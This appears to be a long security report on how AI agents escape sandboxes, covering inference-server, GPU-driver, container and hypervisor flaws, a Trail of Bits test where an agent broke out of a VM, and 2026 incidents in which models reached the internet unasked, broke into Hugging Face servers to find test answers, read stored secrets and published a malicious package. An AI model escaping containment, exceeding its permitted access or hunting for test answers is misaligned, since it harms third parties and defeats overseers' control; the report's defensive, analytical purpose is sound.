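A flaw let anyone with access to the server's programming interface crash the server and might have let them run code on it, according to the maintainers' advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-MRW7-HF4F-83PF* (2025) reproduces. Omri Fainaro and Bary Levy of AXION's security research team found the flaw, which affected versions from 0.10.2 until 0.11.1.

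The repair took three attempts. The first turned prompt embeddings off by default, which protected most operators but left the bug in place for anyone who turned them back on. In January 2026 the maintainers called this fix "not sufficient", as OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) records, and began validating the positions. But PyTorch's switch for its check applies to the whole process. If vLLM handled several parts of a request at once, one part could turn the check off while another still needed it. NixOS's *vLLM* lists 0.26.0 as the version that fixed this problem. By then the maintainers were describing a much smaller danger, a possible crash on servers with prompt embeddings turned on.

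NVIDIA, the largest maker of GPUs for AI, also makes an inference server called Triton, which had memory bugs in its handling of ordinary web requests. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) recounts how a new employee of the security company found two of them in the first month of the job while practising with tools that scan source code for mistakes. The tools flagged possible problems, and the employee worked out by hand whether an attacker could exploit them. Two such finds from a newcomer's exercise suggest that few people had examined this code closely. One of the bugs is probably the buffer overflow in GCVE's *CVE-2025-23310* (2025), which could let an attacker run code on the server. NVIDIA announced that overflow two days after Trail of Bits published its account.

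Other researchers took another Triton flaw to Pwn2Own. According to Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), an attacker needed no login to exploit it and could combine it with other flaws to run code as root. The advisory became public 54 days after NVIDIA received the report. New Triton flaws were still appearing in September 2026, when the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026).

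llama.cpp also comes with a server, which by default accepts requests without checking who sent them. Tokarev and Itach, who work at the security company Cyera, found ten flaws in llama.cpp. Two were use-after-free bugs in the server. If an operator sets it to unload the model after a quiet period, it can free memory that a request is still using. Five of the ten flaws, including these two, had no fix on 1 June 2026. Tokarev and Itach could not complete the disclosure process with the maintainers and eventually published their own patches.

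A confined agent could reach flaws like these only if its sandbox had a network route to the server. Operators sometimes have a reason to provide one, such as letting the agent give parts of its task to other models. The agent could then send the server any request, including ones that no normal program would send. Because the server's process holds the weights and other people's conversations, a model might gain more by breaking into it than by escaping to an ordinary host. Whether this is possible depends on the network rules, as it did with the package service in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. An operator who needs the route can add a small relay that accepts only plain text and writes a new request to the server. Such a relay would have blocked vLLM's sparse tensors, but some server flaws can be triggered by ordinary input.

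### GPU drivers

Programs in a container with a GPU can send requests to the GPU's driver, much of which runs in the host's kernel. On 26 May 2026, NVIDIA announced CVE-2026-24192, a bug in which its Linux driver incorrectly converted a number from one type to another and then wrote past the end of a buffer.

Such a conversion can go wrong even when no sum overflows. The same 32 bits can mean −1 if a program treats the number as signed and 4,294,967,295 if it treats it as unsigned. Suppose one part of a driver treats a length as signed and checks that it is no more than 100. A length of −1 passes, but if the next part treats it as unsigned, it tries to copy about four gigabytes. NVIDIA has not said which numbers its driver confused, so its bug may have worked differently.

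An attacker needed only an ordinary account on the machine to exploit the flaw, which NVIDIA scored 7.8 out of 10. GCVE's *CVE-2026-24192* (2026) lists fixed releases in three driver series: 595.71.05, 580.159.03 and 535.309.01. The same releases fixed a use-after-free bug described in MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026). That bug scored 8.8 because its damage could extend beyond the driver. SUSE, which sells a version of Linux, also lists an integer overflow in the driver's kernel code, which NVIDIA announced in January.

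These were a small part of the total. On 30 September NVIDIA announced 114 flaws, 98 of them in its drivers for Windows and Linux. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) mentions integer overflows, out-of-bounds accesses, uses of freed memory, type confusion and faulty access control among the causes.

How much a virtual machine helps depends on how the operator shares the GPU. If one guest gets a whole GPU, the driver runs in the guest's own kernel, and a bug in the driver stays inside the virtual machine. The guest can then send commands straight to the card, however, so flaws in the card's firmware still matter, and the September list included some. But GPUs are expensive, and NVIDIA sells software, called vGPU, that divides one card among several guests. Its manager runs on the host and handles requests from all the guests, much like the code for an imitated device. Both May flaws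 affected the manager as well as the driver. The worst September flaw, which HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) rates 9.9 out of 10, was in the manager for Linux.

The hardware can also fail. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reported an attack that gained root access to the host by flipping bits in the GPU's memory chips. Better driver code would not prevent these bit flips.

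The driver is the easiest software in this section for a confined model to reach. An agent in a container with a GPU can call the driver directly from its own programs, without anyone else loading a file or opening a network route. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, told administrators to start by updating machines that share GPUs or run other people's programs, which describes an agent's host well. Agents that edit documents or fix web pages don't need a GPU, so their operators can avoid the problem by not providing one. Agents that train models are harder to protect because they need a GPU, and the best arrangement for them seems to be a whole GPU in a separate virtual machine.

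### The tool that puts GPUs into containers

NVIDIA Container Toolkit makes a host's GPU and driver files available inside a container. While the container is starting, the toolkit runs small programs called hooks, which have far more power over the host than the container will have. In July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in these hooks, CVE-2025-23266, that let an attacker escape the container. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* gives NVIDIA's severity score of 9.0 and says that an attacker could run code with elevated permissions. The flaw affected every version up to 1.17.7.

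Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Container Toolkit and GPU Operator* (2025) classes this bug as an untrusted search path, meaning that a program looks for code to load in a place that an attacker can influence. The program then loads and runs the wrong code without any faulty memory access, so this was not a memory bug. An earlier escape through the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, was not a memory bug either, and bounds checks would not have stopped either one. NVIDIA described CVE-2024-0132 as a timing flaw, in which the toolkit checked something and then used it after it could have changed.

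To use either flaw, an attacker needs some control over a container before it starts, usually by supplying its image, the files it starts from. Cloud companies that run customers' images on shared GPU machines were therefore the most exposed. An agent inside a container that is already running could not use either flaw, but some coding agents build images as part of their work. If a platform started one of those images with a GPU attached, the agent would have the same opportunity as a malicious customer.

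### New code with old mistakes

Some of these flaws are inherited from other software. vLLM got its out-of-bounds write from PyTorch, and programs built on llama.cpp got its overflows. In other cases, programmers repeated an old mistake in new code. llama.cpp is almost twenty years younger than QEMU's floppy controller, but both let data from outsiders determine where a program would write without properly checking that the write would fit. Replacing old code would therefore not be enough to eliminate such bugs.

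It is harder to say how common these bugs are, because a sample of documented flaws leaves out software that researchers checked and found no flaws in. There is also little evidence that attackers have used them. When the records came out, the US cybersecurity agency noted a public demonstration for CVE-2026-27940 and no known exploitation of the two driver flaws from May, though these early assessments may be out of date. By contrast, Wiz had used container escapes similar to CVE-2025-23266 to reach sensitive customer data at two live services, Replicate and DigitalOcean.

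The sample is therefore evidence that AI software has the same kinds of memory and arithmetic bugs as older software, but only weak evidence that these bugs are its weakest point. It also suggests that the risk varies widely between agents. An agent with no GPU, no route to an inference server and no way to have its files or images loaded elsewhere can reach almost none of this code, so its operator can concentrate on the kernel and the hypervisor.

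## The Trail of Bits test of virtual machines against an AI agent

People chose where to look for most of the flaws described so far, even when an AI model helped them. In August 2026, Artem Dinaburg, a researcher at Trail of Bits, left that choice to an agent. Dinaburg gave it access to an ordinary virtual machine and told it to break out. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg counts three escapes, but the agent completed only two and crashed the host in the other case.

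### A flag on a workstation

The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company trained the specialised version to be better at finding zero-days (flaws that a program's maintainers don't yet know about) and building exploits, and to refuse fewer risky requests. Only approved security workers can use it.

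The target was a QEMU guest running on KVM on Dinaburg's own Linux workstation. Dinaburg would normally have used this setup to confine an agent. The workstation had an AMD processor and ran Debian 12, an older version of Debian. Dinaburg presented the task as a capture-the-flag game, which the agent would win by reading a particular file outside the guest. The agent could do anything inside the guest, and it downloaded source code and research papers as it worked.

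Dinaburg launched the agent on the host and let it log in to the guest from there, because failed attempts were likely to crash the guest and any agent running inside it. This setup made cheating possible, so Dinaburg planned to check any final exploit for it.

The agent worked for about 12 hours with little prompting. It dropped approaches that failed, wrote its own small test programs and handed parts of the work to other agents. Dinaburg's main job was to restart the workstation by hand whenever the host's kernel froze.

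### Three states of repair

Dinaburg made the host harder to attack after each success:

| Software on the host | Flaws the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 12 with an out-of-date kernel | Januscape, disclosed a few weeks earlier | Host crashed, no escape |
| Debian 12 with all its updates | A known flaw in libslirp and a libslirp bug that had been fixed without a security label | Escape |
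| Debian's kernel, with the newest QEMU and libslirp built from source | Three zero-days and one kernel flaw that Debian had not yet fixed | Escape |

About an hour into the test, the agent found that the host's kernel still had Januscape, the use-after-free in KVM from July, and wrote an exploit for it. The exploit froze the host. Dinaburg has "no doubt" that it would have worked after some revision, and counts it as a win. That seems generous, because *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026), a July post on Ubuntu's blog, had already described a public demonstration that could crash a host.

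After Dinaburg updated the kernel, the agent turned to libslirp, a library that QEMU can use to give a guest a network connection. Dinaburg had not known the library existed. Debian 12's copy contained two bugs that the library's developers had already fixed, and the agent used them to escape.

Dinaburg then built the newest QEMU and libslirp from their developers' source code, leaving out every QEMU feature the guest didn't need. This time the agent began with the services the guest could reach over the network. It found a flawed printing service on the host, but the host's AppArmor restrictions kept the agent from the files it needed. It then tried to read the host's memory through flaws in the processor, but this was too unreliable. After that failed, it searched the source code of the kernel, QEMU and their libraries for new bugs, and found enough to escape again.

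The agent looked for an easier way out before attacking the hypervisor, and when it found none that worked, the hypervisor contained it for only hours. This order matters to whether low-level bugs are the weak point of AI isolation, because a hypervisor's clean record is weak evidence of its security while an easier way out exists.

### The flaws by class

Dinaburg lists eight flaws from the last stage of the test, four that the agent used in its escape and four that it did not. The table sorts them by the kind of mistake, with the state of each repair when Dinaburg published the list in late August:

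| Component | Mistake | Class | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEMU | Did not check whether two areas of memory overlapped | Bounds | None yet |
| QEMU | Kept a small buffer after the display changed mode | Length | Made after the agent found the flaw |
| QEMU | Let a count of requests fall below zero after a reset | Counter | None yet |
| libslirp | Mishandled pieces of a packet with headers of different lengths | Length | None yet |
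| libslirp | Kept data from beyond a packet's stated length | Length | None yet |
| KVM | Did not update a record of the guest's memory | Stale state | In the main kernel only |
| KVM | Reused an old record after the guest's memory had changed | Stale state | In the main kernel, not in Debian 12's |
| CUPS, the printing service | Let the guest reach a credential for the host | Configuration | In newer versions, not in Debian 12's |

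Five of the eight are mistakes about bounds, lengths or counts, like VENOM and VMware's arithmetic flaws. The QEMU counter bug is an integer underflow, and so is part of the known libslirp flaw from the second stage. The classes overlap a little. QEMU's display code drew 1,024 bytes into a buffer with room for 96, which is a length error, but the buffer was too small only because it dated from an earlier display mode.

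The KVM flaws instead involve outdated records of guest memory. KVM sometimes has to keep its own record of where each part of a guest's memory lies on the host, and it must correct that record whenever the guest rearranges its memory. If it misses a change, it keeps using a record that no longer matches the guest's memory. Red Hat traces Januscape to the same sort of mismatch. A bounds check may not catch this mistake, because an outdated record can point to memory that exists and that the kernel is allowed to use.

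Six of the eight flaws were unknown when the agent found them, and maintainers had repaired two of those six by the time Dinaburg published. The agent needed only three of the six to escape. It could not use the display flaw because Dinaburg's guest had no display. Leaving out unused devices therefore reduced the agent's options, but enough code remained for it to find others.

### The same agent against Firecracker

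Dinaburg also tested the agent against Firecracker. The agent froze the machine again, through further flaws in the Linux kernel, but did not escape. Dinaburg thinks it might have escaped with more time, but still considers Firecracker a substantially harder target.

The agent may have failed to escape Firecracker because five of the eight flaws were in QEMU or libslirp, which Firecracker doesn't use. The guest's route to the printing service also went through libslirp, so it would have been missing too. That leaves KVM, which Firecracker depends on as much as QEMU does. The comparison fits the idea that a small monitor makes escape harder, but Firecracker's memory-safe language may also have mattered, and one failed attempt isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

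Firecracker also did not keep the host running, which would matter on a shared server. Linux developers had already fixed every kernel flaw the agent used to freeze the host, so a newer kernel would have prevented these particular crashes.

### How far the result extends

Schneier (2026) wrote in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that the approach "won't work." Dinaburg concluded only that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain an agent with strong hacking skills. The evidence supports Dinaburg's narrower conclusion, with some reservations.

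Dinaburg tested one model on one machine and did not report repeated trials, so two escapes in three stages should not be read as a success rate. Another run might have taken much longer or found nothing.

The age of the distribution matters more for some stages than for others. Debian's *Security support for Bookworm handed over to the LTS team* (2026) records that regular support for Debian 12 had ended on 12 July, when a team of long-term maintainers took over. The second escape depended on Debian 12's old copy of libslirp. The third did not, but the host still used Debian's kernel, and one of the four flaws was already absent from the newest kernel. No stage used a fully up-to-date host. On such a host, the agent might have found a substitute for the missing flaw, or it might have been stuck.

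Dinaburg had also turned off the kernel's defences against processor flaws, which would worry anyone who rents out servers. This probably made little difference to the outcome, because the agent tried to exploit such flaws and gave up.

Starting the agent on the host was a larger advantage. Checking the final exploit would show whether the agent had simply opened the file from outside, but an agent on the host can also find out which kernel and libraries the host is running. An agent inside a guest would have to infer or guess much of this, and it would stop when the guest crashed unless something outside restarted it. Dinaburg's agent could carry on from its notes after a person restarted the whole workstation.

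Nobody was trying to stop the agent, either. A company monitoring its servers would notice a host that kept freezing, and would probably shut down the sandbox responsible long before 12 hours had passed. Dinaburg recommends this kind of monitoring, along with time limits and a fresh environment for each task. But a developer who leaves an agent working overnight on a personal computer may have no monitoring, and the test reproduces that situation fairly well.

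Most people don't use GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's own test of risky security requests, it carried out 95.0%, while the ordinary model, GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out 1.5%. The two differ mainly in willingness, and relying on an agent to refuse is a poor way to isolate it. Sol later did much of the reasoning in the discovery of PwnEscape, which suggests that it was not far behind GPT-5.6-Cyber in skill.

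### The patch gap

The patch gap is the time between a fix appearing in the original project and its reaching the machines that need it. Developers of QEMU or Linux usually add a fix to their newest code first. A distribution such as Debian then has to backport it, or copy it into the older version that its users run, and the owner of each machine has to install the result. Dinaburg's test showed delays at both of these later steps. Debian 12 had not adopted the existing libslirp fixes, and Dinaburg had not installed the available kernel update that removed Januscape.

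A distribution can reasonably leave a hole open, as Debian did with the known libslirp flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-9539* (2026) dates the flaw's publication to 24 June 2026 and gives it a medium score, 6.5 out of 10. An attacker needs high privileges inside the guest and can only read the host process's memory, not change it. Ubuntu shipped a fix three weeks after publication, in *USN-8550-1* (2026). Debian's security team fixed Debian 13 but postponed the fix for Debian 12, calling the flaw a "minor issue". Debian's *CVE-2026-9539* still listed Debian 12 as vulnerable in early December, more than five months after publication.

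The flaw is minor for someone who trusts the software in a guest, but Dinaburg's agent had full control of its guest, and the flaw gave it half of what it needed to escape.

Upgrading to Debian 13, the current stable release, would have fixed this flaw but left others unrepaired. In early December, Debian listed five unrepaired libslirp flaws in Debian 12 and five in Debian 13, with four appearing on both lists. Only the development versions had all the fixes, and most people avoid those on machines that have to be reliable.

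### Fixes without a security label

Two of the bugs in Dinaburg's test, one in libslirp and the other in KVM, had been fixed without anyone recognising them as security problems, so neither had a CVE number, the label that marks a security flaw. A distribution that backports fixes has to choose among thousands of changes, and it looks first for those with a CVE number. Debian's users were left with the old code, and a scan for known flaws would not have reported either bug.

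Developers often can't tell which label a fix deserves. The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* explains that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, but that this is often not evident when someone fixes it. The kernel's developers therefore assign a CVE number to every fix they identify as a possible security issue, and warn users to assume that the developers have missed some.

KVM's rules make such omissions more likely. Developers can mark a change as a fix for an earlier mistake, but in KVM's code for Intel and AMD processors, this doesn't by default send the change to the kernel's stable versions, on which distributions rely. The developer has to request that separately, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *KVM x86*. The kernel project automatically assigns a number to a fix only once it is in a stable version. If a developer doesn't realise that a KVM bug is dangerous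 and so doesn't make the request, the fix isn't added to the stable kernel and doesn't get the number that would alert distributions to it. This may be what happened to the KVM fix missing from Dinaburg's kernel.

QEMU also leaves some fixes unlabelled on purpose. Under its security guide, maintainers should treat low-severity problems as routine bugs, without a CVE number, and fix them "when time allows". The guide also excludes many crashes that only the guest's administrator can cause, since that person mostly harms their own machine. These rules are sensible for volunteers with too many reports, but they depend on someone being able to judge a bug's importance by looking at that bug alone.

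An attacker doesn't need the label, because the repaired code is public. People rarely found it worthwhile to read thousands of dull changes in search of one that revealed a dangerous flaw. An agent can do this with little effort, and it can check whether a particular target has the fix. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches security testing, observed in July that the time between a fix and someone else reconstructing the flaw was shrinking quickly. An attacker may not even need the fix. Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes a programmer whose agents found an exploit before the patch was public, knowing only roughly what the flaw was about.

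QEMU's maintainers have responded by generally refusing requests to keep flaws found by automated tools private for longer than it takes to fix them. QEMU's *Security Process* states that such flaws are very likely to be rediscovered, perhaps many times. The policy leaves attackers less time to use a flaw that only they know about. But the proposed fix becomes public when the maintainers send it for review, and everyone who depends on a distribution is exposed until the distribution packages it. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) warned that organisations might have only hours to install fixes.

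The kernel's developers advise applying every released change instead of choosing the ones that look important, and Dinaburg now considers a distribution with rapid updates a requirement. Frequent updates are expensive for a company with many servers to restart. Updating would have prevented the second escape, because both libslirp bugs were already gone from the newest version. But updates don't protect against flaws that nobody has found yet, and the agent found five of those in fully updated QEMU and libslirp code.

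## How AI laboratories' isolation failed in 2026

In the Trail of Bits test, Dinaburg ordered an agent to break out of a virtual machine, and it did, mostly by exploiting memory and arithmetic bugs. In 2026, models at OpenAI, Anthropic and two organisations that test models for them also reached systems outside their test environments, although nobody had asked them to. Most of these models got out through an open network connection or a service they had permission to use.

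### OpenAI's package service and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test that requires a model to write working exploits, to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking so it could measure the models' full ability. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a third-party program that OpenAI ran on its own network.

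According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to get online on 8 July. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred it might have the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Agents that could not write an exploit went looking for the answer, and impossible tasks seem to have been part of the reason. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory.

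In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had reached the internet through a zero-day in the package service. A month later, it added in its technical report that two agents had separately gained root in the virtual machine around their sandboxes on 9 July, but it has not disclosed how. Root access alone did not get the second agent online, because OpenAI's network controls blocked it until it went through Artifactory. Nor was root access necessary, since other agents had reached the internet the day before.

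The Artifactory flaws that OpenAI describes are logic flaws. The program fetched things it should have refused to and accepted logins and data it should have rejected. Bounds checks would not have helped here or against the escapes through NVIDIA's container tool.

Agents did later exploit a memory bug inside OpenAI's own network. On 19 July they used CVE-2026-53362, a flaw in the Linux kernel, to escape a container that held Artifactory. AhnLab's *Linux Kernel Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53362)* classifies the flaw as an out-of-bounds write in networking code. SentinelOne dates its publication to 4 July, 15 days before the escape. The agents adapted an exploit that was already available, which gave them root access to the host machine.

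OpenAI says the kernel exploit contributed nothing to the Hugging Face intrusion, which was over by then. The exploit may also have mattered less inside OpenAI than it first appears, because OpenAI's timeline shows agents reading 956 of the company's stored secrets more than an hour before it succeeded. Still, models that nobody had told to escape used a low-level bug to break out of a container. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 27 August (Corgea, 2026), possibly because OpenAI had published its findings the day before.

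### Tests with the internet left on

Irregular is a security company that runs hacking tests on AI developers' models. On 29 July it told OpenAI that a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. OpenAI (2026) explained that a fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. A model mistook the real website for part of the exercise and broke in through a basic security flaw, without needing a zero-day or a sophisticated escape.

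A day later Anthropic disclosed three incidents from tests it had run with Irregular. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) attributes them to a misunderstanding between the two companies, which left internet access on although the models' instructions said there was none. The models got into real organisations' systems through common flaws such as weak passwords and services that required no login. Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026) reports that one model accessed a production database, another published a malicious Python package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

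In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, which involved the same partner and the same kind of cause. By then Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave agents internet access in a test that began on 25 July so that they could download tools. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which among other things registered accounts with outside companies. The institute had told the agents which networks to attack but had not specified how they could use the open internet, and it thinks this omission may have contributed to the events.

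### The September pause

On 20 September a model in training at OpenAI contacted an outside chatbot. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) attributes this to a misconfigured DNS resolver, a server that looks up the network addresses of websites. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models and resumed on 1 October. Right after the July incident, it had separately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use online tools.

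Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, so the model kept its access and the run continued for about two and a half more hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

OpenAI had also been slow to act before the July intrusion, although it had warning in time to limit the damage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had noticed agents getting online in May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue.

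### The causes compared

| Date in 2026 | Event | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed in July and September | Claude models reach outside systems from Irregular's tests, in four incidents | Misconfiguration |
| Reported 29 July | An OpenAI model breaks into a real website from Irregular's test | Misconfiguration |
| 8 July | OpenAI's agents get online through the package service | Logic flaw on a permitted network path |
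| 9 July | Two agents gain root in the virtual machine around their sandboxes | Not disclosed |
| 19 July | Agents leave a container on OpenAI's network | Memory bug |
| 25 to 28 July | Models go beyond the scope of the AI Security Institute's test | Permitted network path |
| 20 September | A model in training contacts an outside chatbot | Misconfiguration |

Only one of these causes is known to be a memory bug, and fixing it would not have kept any of the models off the internet. (Agents also found a memory bug at Hugging Face, which leaked a little of one server's memory, but they took over its servers through other flaws.)

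The table makes misconfiguration look more common than it may be. Five of the incidents happened in a single test environment, run by Irregular, so they are closer to one mistake than to five. They also don't show how strong the sandboxes were, because the models had an open connection and believed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise, so they had no reason to attack a kernel or a hypervisor. The same is true of the AI Security Institute's test. Only OpenAI's two cases involved a model getting past a working barrier, and the barrier in September already had a hole in it.

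### What OpenAI's red team found

On 20 July OpenAI required all workloads in its research container service to run in microVMs, and it later removed Artifactory from that service. It then ran a large red-teaming campaign in which its own models attacked its research environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports the escapes from "hardened virtual machines". The press accounts omit the type of flaws the agents combined, so the strongest evidence from the campaign doesn't yet support either side.

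The agents also found new routes to the internet. The Hacker News reported that some routes used flaws in services for metrics, logging and authentication, and others used misconfigured DNS and firewall controls. In one test, OpenAI assumed that an agent had already taken over a host, and the agent still found a way past the firewall. In another, agents in separate microVMs exchanged test secrets through timing differences in the processor's cache, a side channel that requires neither a network connection nor a memory bug.

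OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and says it will do so until alignment, monitoring and security improve enough to justify more access. It stored a large number of web pages in advance so that the models can still practise searching and browsing. OpenAI also worked on the shutdown problem, and says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

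Going offline directly addresses the causes of the July and September incidents but does much less about low-level bugs. A model that takes over its host might still reach other sandboxes or stored credentials without internet access, so the hypervisor now matters more to OpenAI than it did in July.

### The flaw in Brotli

The campaign also led to the discovery of CVE-2026-111497, a flaw in Brotli, Google's widely used compression library. The official record, quoted in OpenSourceMalware's *CVE-2026-111497 Brotli Bug Reaches Far Beyond Node.js* (2026), describes a buffer overflow in the C decoder. The flaw affects versions 1.0.3 to 1.2.0.

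VPNLab.io's *Brotli flaw CVE-2026-111497 hits Node.js, Python and Bun* (2026) reports the cause given in the advisory for Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript on servers. The decoder treated an error in the compressed data as a sign that more data was coming, so it kept adding bytes to an eight-byte buffer and wrote past the end. The flaw is therefore an out-of-bounds write, and the advisory describes no integer overflow. The original mistake was in the logic, but a bounds check would have stopped the dangerous write. Legge (2025), in *CVE-2020-36846*, records an earlier Brotli flaw that did come from arithmetic, an integer overflow in the copy of the library inside a Perl module.

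*Broccoli2shell* (Bar, 2026) credits Khai Tran and Sylvie Mayer of OpenAI's Codex Security team with discovering the bug in 2026, and says that Ron Masas of the security company Imperva showed it was exploitable. The bug scored 9.2 out of 10. Fixes came out between 21 and 23 October, but the decoder is small and easy to copy, so many other projects contain their own copies. OpenSourceMalware warns that each copy needs a separate fix.

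Brotli can be part of an isolation boundary even though it is not part of a hypervisor or a kernel. The affected software includes Envoy, a proxy that companies use to control traffic between services. If an agent's only connection runs through a proxy that decompresses what the agent sends, a bug in the decompressor might let the agent take over the proxy and ignore its rules. That would be a memory bug on a permitted network path, so it would belong in two of the table's categories. The Hacker News does not report that any of OpenAI's agents escaped this way.

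### Container escapes on request

SandboxEscapeBench (Marchand et al.), the AI Security Institute's benchmark, measures how well models escape containers when told to. Four of its 18 tasks involve Kubernetes, eight involve container software and its settings, and six involve the kernel. The researchers graded the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to complete them. Tasks at levels 1 and 2 would take less than half an hour.

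The early models reliably exploited easy misconfigurations, but their success rate was at most 40% on level 3 and zero on levels 4 and 5. Many of their attempts cost only about a dollar. Claude Mythos Preview later solved every task at least once in five attempts, though with a budget 40 times as large. The sandbox had stopped responding in all 14 of its failed attempts, which suggests that the failures came more from unreliable exploits than from a lack of further approaches to try.

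While building the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues discovered that models were escaping in four unintended ways. In two of them, the models logged in to the outer virtual machine with default credentials instead of attacking the planted weakness.

### Two readings of the record

One reading is that memory bugs matter less than network mistakes. Removing every memory bug from OpenAI's software would not have protected Hugging Face, but removing one package service probably would have. Network mistakes also recur. The September misconfiguration appeared two months after an incident that led OpenAI to review its whole research environment, and OpenAI's red team then found several more misconfigurations. Most agents that leave a sandbox are searching for something specific, such as the answer to a test. If it is on the internet, control of the host helps them only as a step towards a connection.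 On 9 July, an agent with root in its virtual machine still could not get online until it used Artifactory.

The other reading is that models left low-level bugs alone because they had easier routes, as Dinaburg's agent did at first. The agents at OpenAI used a kernel flaw 15 days after its publication, once they reached a system where it was useful. OpenAI's red team escaped from virtual machines when that was the goal. If this reading is right, the share of escapes that use memory bugs will rise as laboratories close their network paths, even if the number of such bugs stays the same.

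The 2026 incidents fit both readings about equally well, because under either one a model would leave through an open connection if it had one. The red-team results and the benchmark favour the second reading, but only as evidence of ability, because the models in them were instructed to escape. An agent working on an ordinary task, such as a spreadsheet, may give up long before it looks for a flaw in KVM.

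OpenAI already has some of the evidence that could distinguish between the two readings. It could disclose what kind of flaw gave two agents root on 9 July, and what kinds let its red team escape the virtual machines. A careless setting would support the first reading, and a memory bug would support the second. OpenAI's transcripts should also show what the agents tried before they turned to Artifactory. Repeated failed attacks on the kernel would indicate that the low-level boundary was strong, but if the agents never attacked the kernel, the boundary's survival is weak evidence of its strength.

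More convincing evidence would come from an experiment that gave the same model the same ordinary task and budget in two environments. One would have the usual network mistakes but as few memory bugs as possible, and the other would have a tightly closed network around a standard, fully updated kernel and hypervisor. Researchers would then compare how often the model escaped from each and how much of its budget it used. SandboxEscapeBench can't provide this comparison, because its designers planted the weaknesses and told the models to escape. OpenAI's red team could come closer to providing it by publishing its failed attempts along with its successes.

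The results of OpenAI's offline policy may also answer the question over time. If its sandboxes rarely fail now that the models have no live internet connection, memory bugs were probably secondary. If models start escaping through the kernel or the hypervisor instead, such escapes were rare before mostly because they weren't worth the effort.

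## Safe languages and formal proof: Android and seL4

OpenAI could close a network path by taking its training offline, but low-level bugs are harder to remove because nobody has a list of them. Two methods remove whole classes of bugs at once, including bugs that nobody has found. Programmers can use a language whose compiler rejects most memory errors, or they can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Google has years of data on the first method from Android, its phone operating system. The best-known result of the second is seL4, a small kernel.

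### What Rust's rules prevent

In C, any part of a program can keep the address of a block of memory and use it at any time. Rust restricts this through ownership. Each block has one owner, and the program frees the block when its owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the block, but the compiler rejects the program if a borrow could outlast the owner. At any moment, a block can have either one borrower that may change it or any number that may only read it.

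| Bug | What Rust does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds access, as in VENOM | Compares each position with the buffer's length and stops the program if it doesn't fit | Running |
| Use-after-free, as in Januscape | Rejects code that could use a borrow after the owner has gone | Compiling |
| Double free | Lets only the owner free a block, and rejects any use of a former owner | Compiling |
| Type confusion | Gives each value a fixed type, and makes code check which kind of value it has if there are several | Both |
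| Uninitialised memory, as in VMware's vSockets leak | Rejects code that reads a variable before setting it | Compiling |
| Two threads changing the same data at once | Rejects the sharing unless a lock or something similar protects the data | Compiling |

The checks made while compiling add no overhead when the program runs, and they cover every path through the code, including untested ones.

None of these rules concerns arithmetic. When a result doesn't fit its type, a Rust debug build, which programmers use for testing, stops the program. A release build, which users normally receive, lets the number wrap round by default, because checking every calculation takes time. Programmers can turn the check on for release builds with one setting, or protect a single calculation by using a function that reports a failure instead of wrapping.

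The bounds check usually keeps a wrapped number from damaging memory, but it can help only if the program uses that number to reach into a buffer. Suppose that a service in Rust lets an agent send 4,000,000,000 bytes out of its sandbox, and keeps the running total in an unsigned 32-bit number:

- The agent has sent 3,999,999,000 bytes and asks to send 300,000,000 more.
- The new total should be 4,299,999,000, but it wraps round to 5,031,704.
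- This is below the limit, so the service allows the transfer. The agent has almost its whole allowance again.

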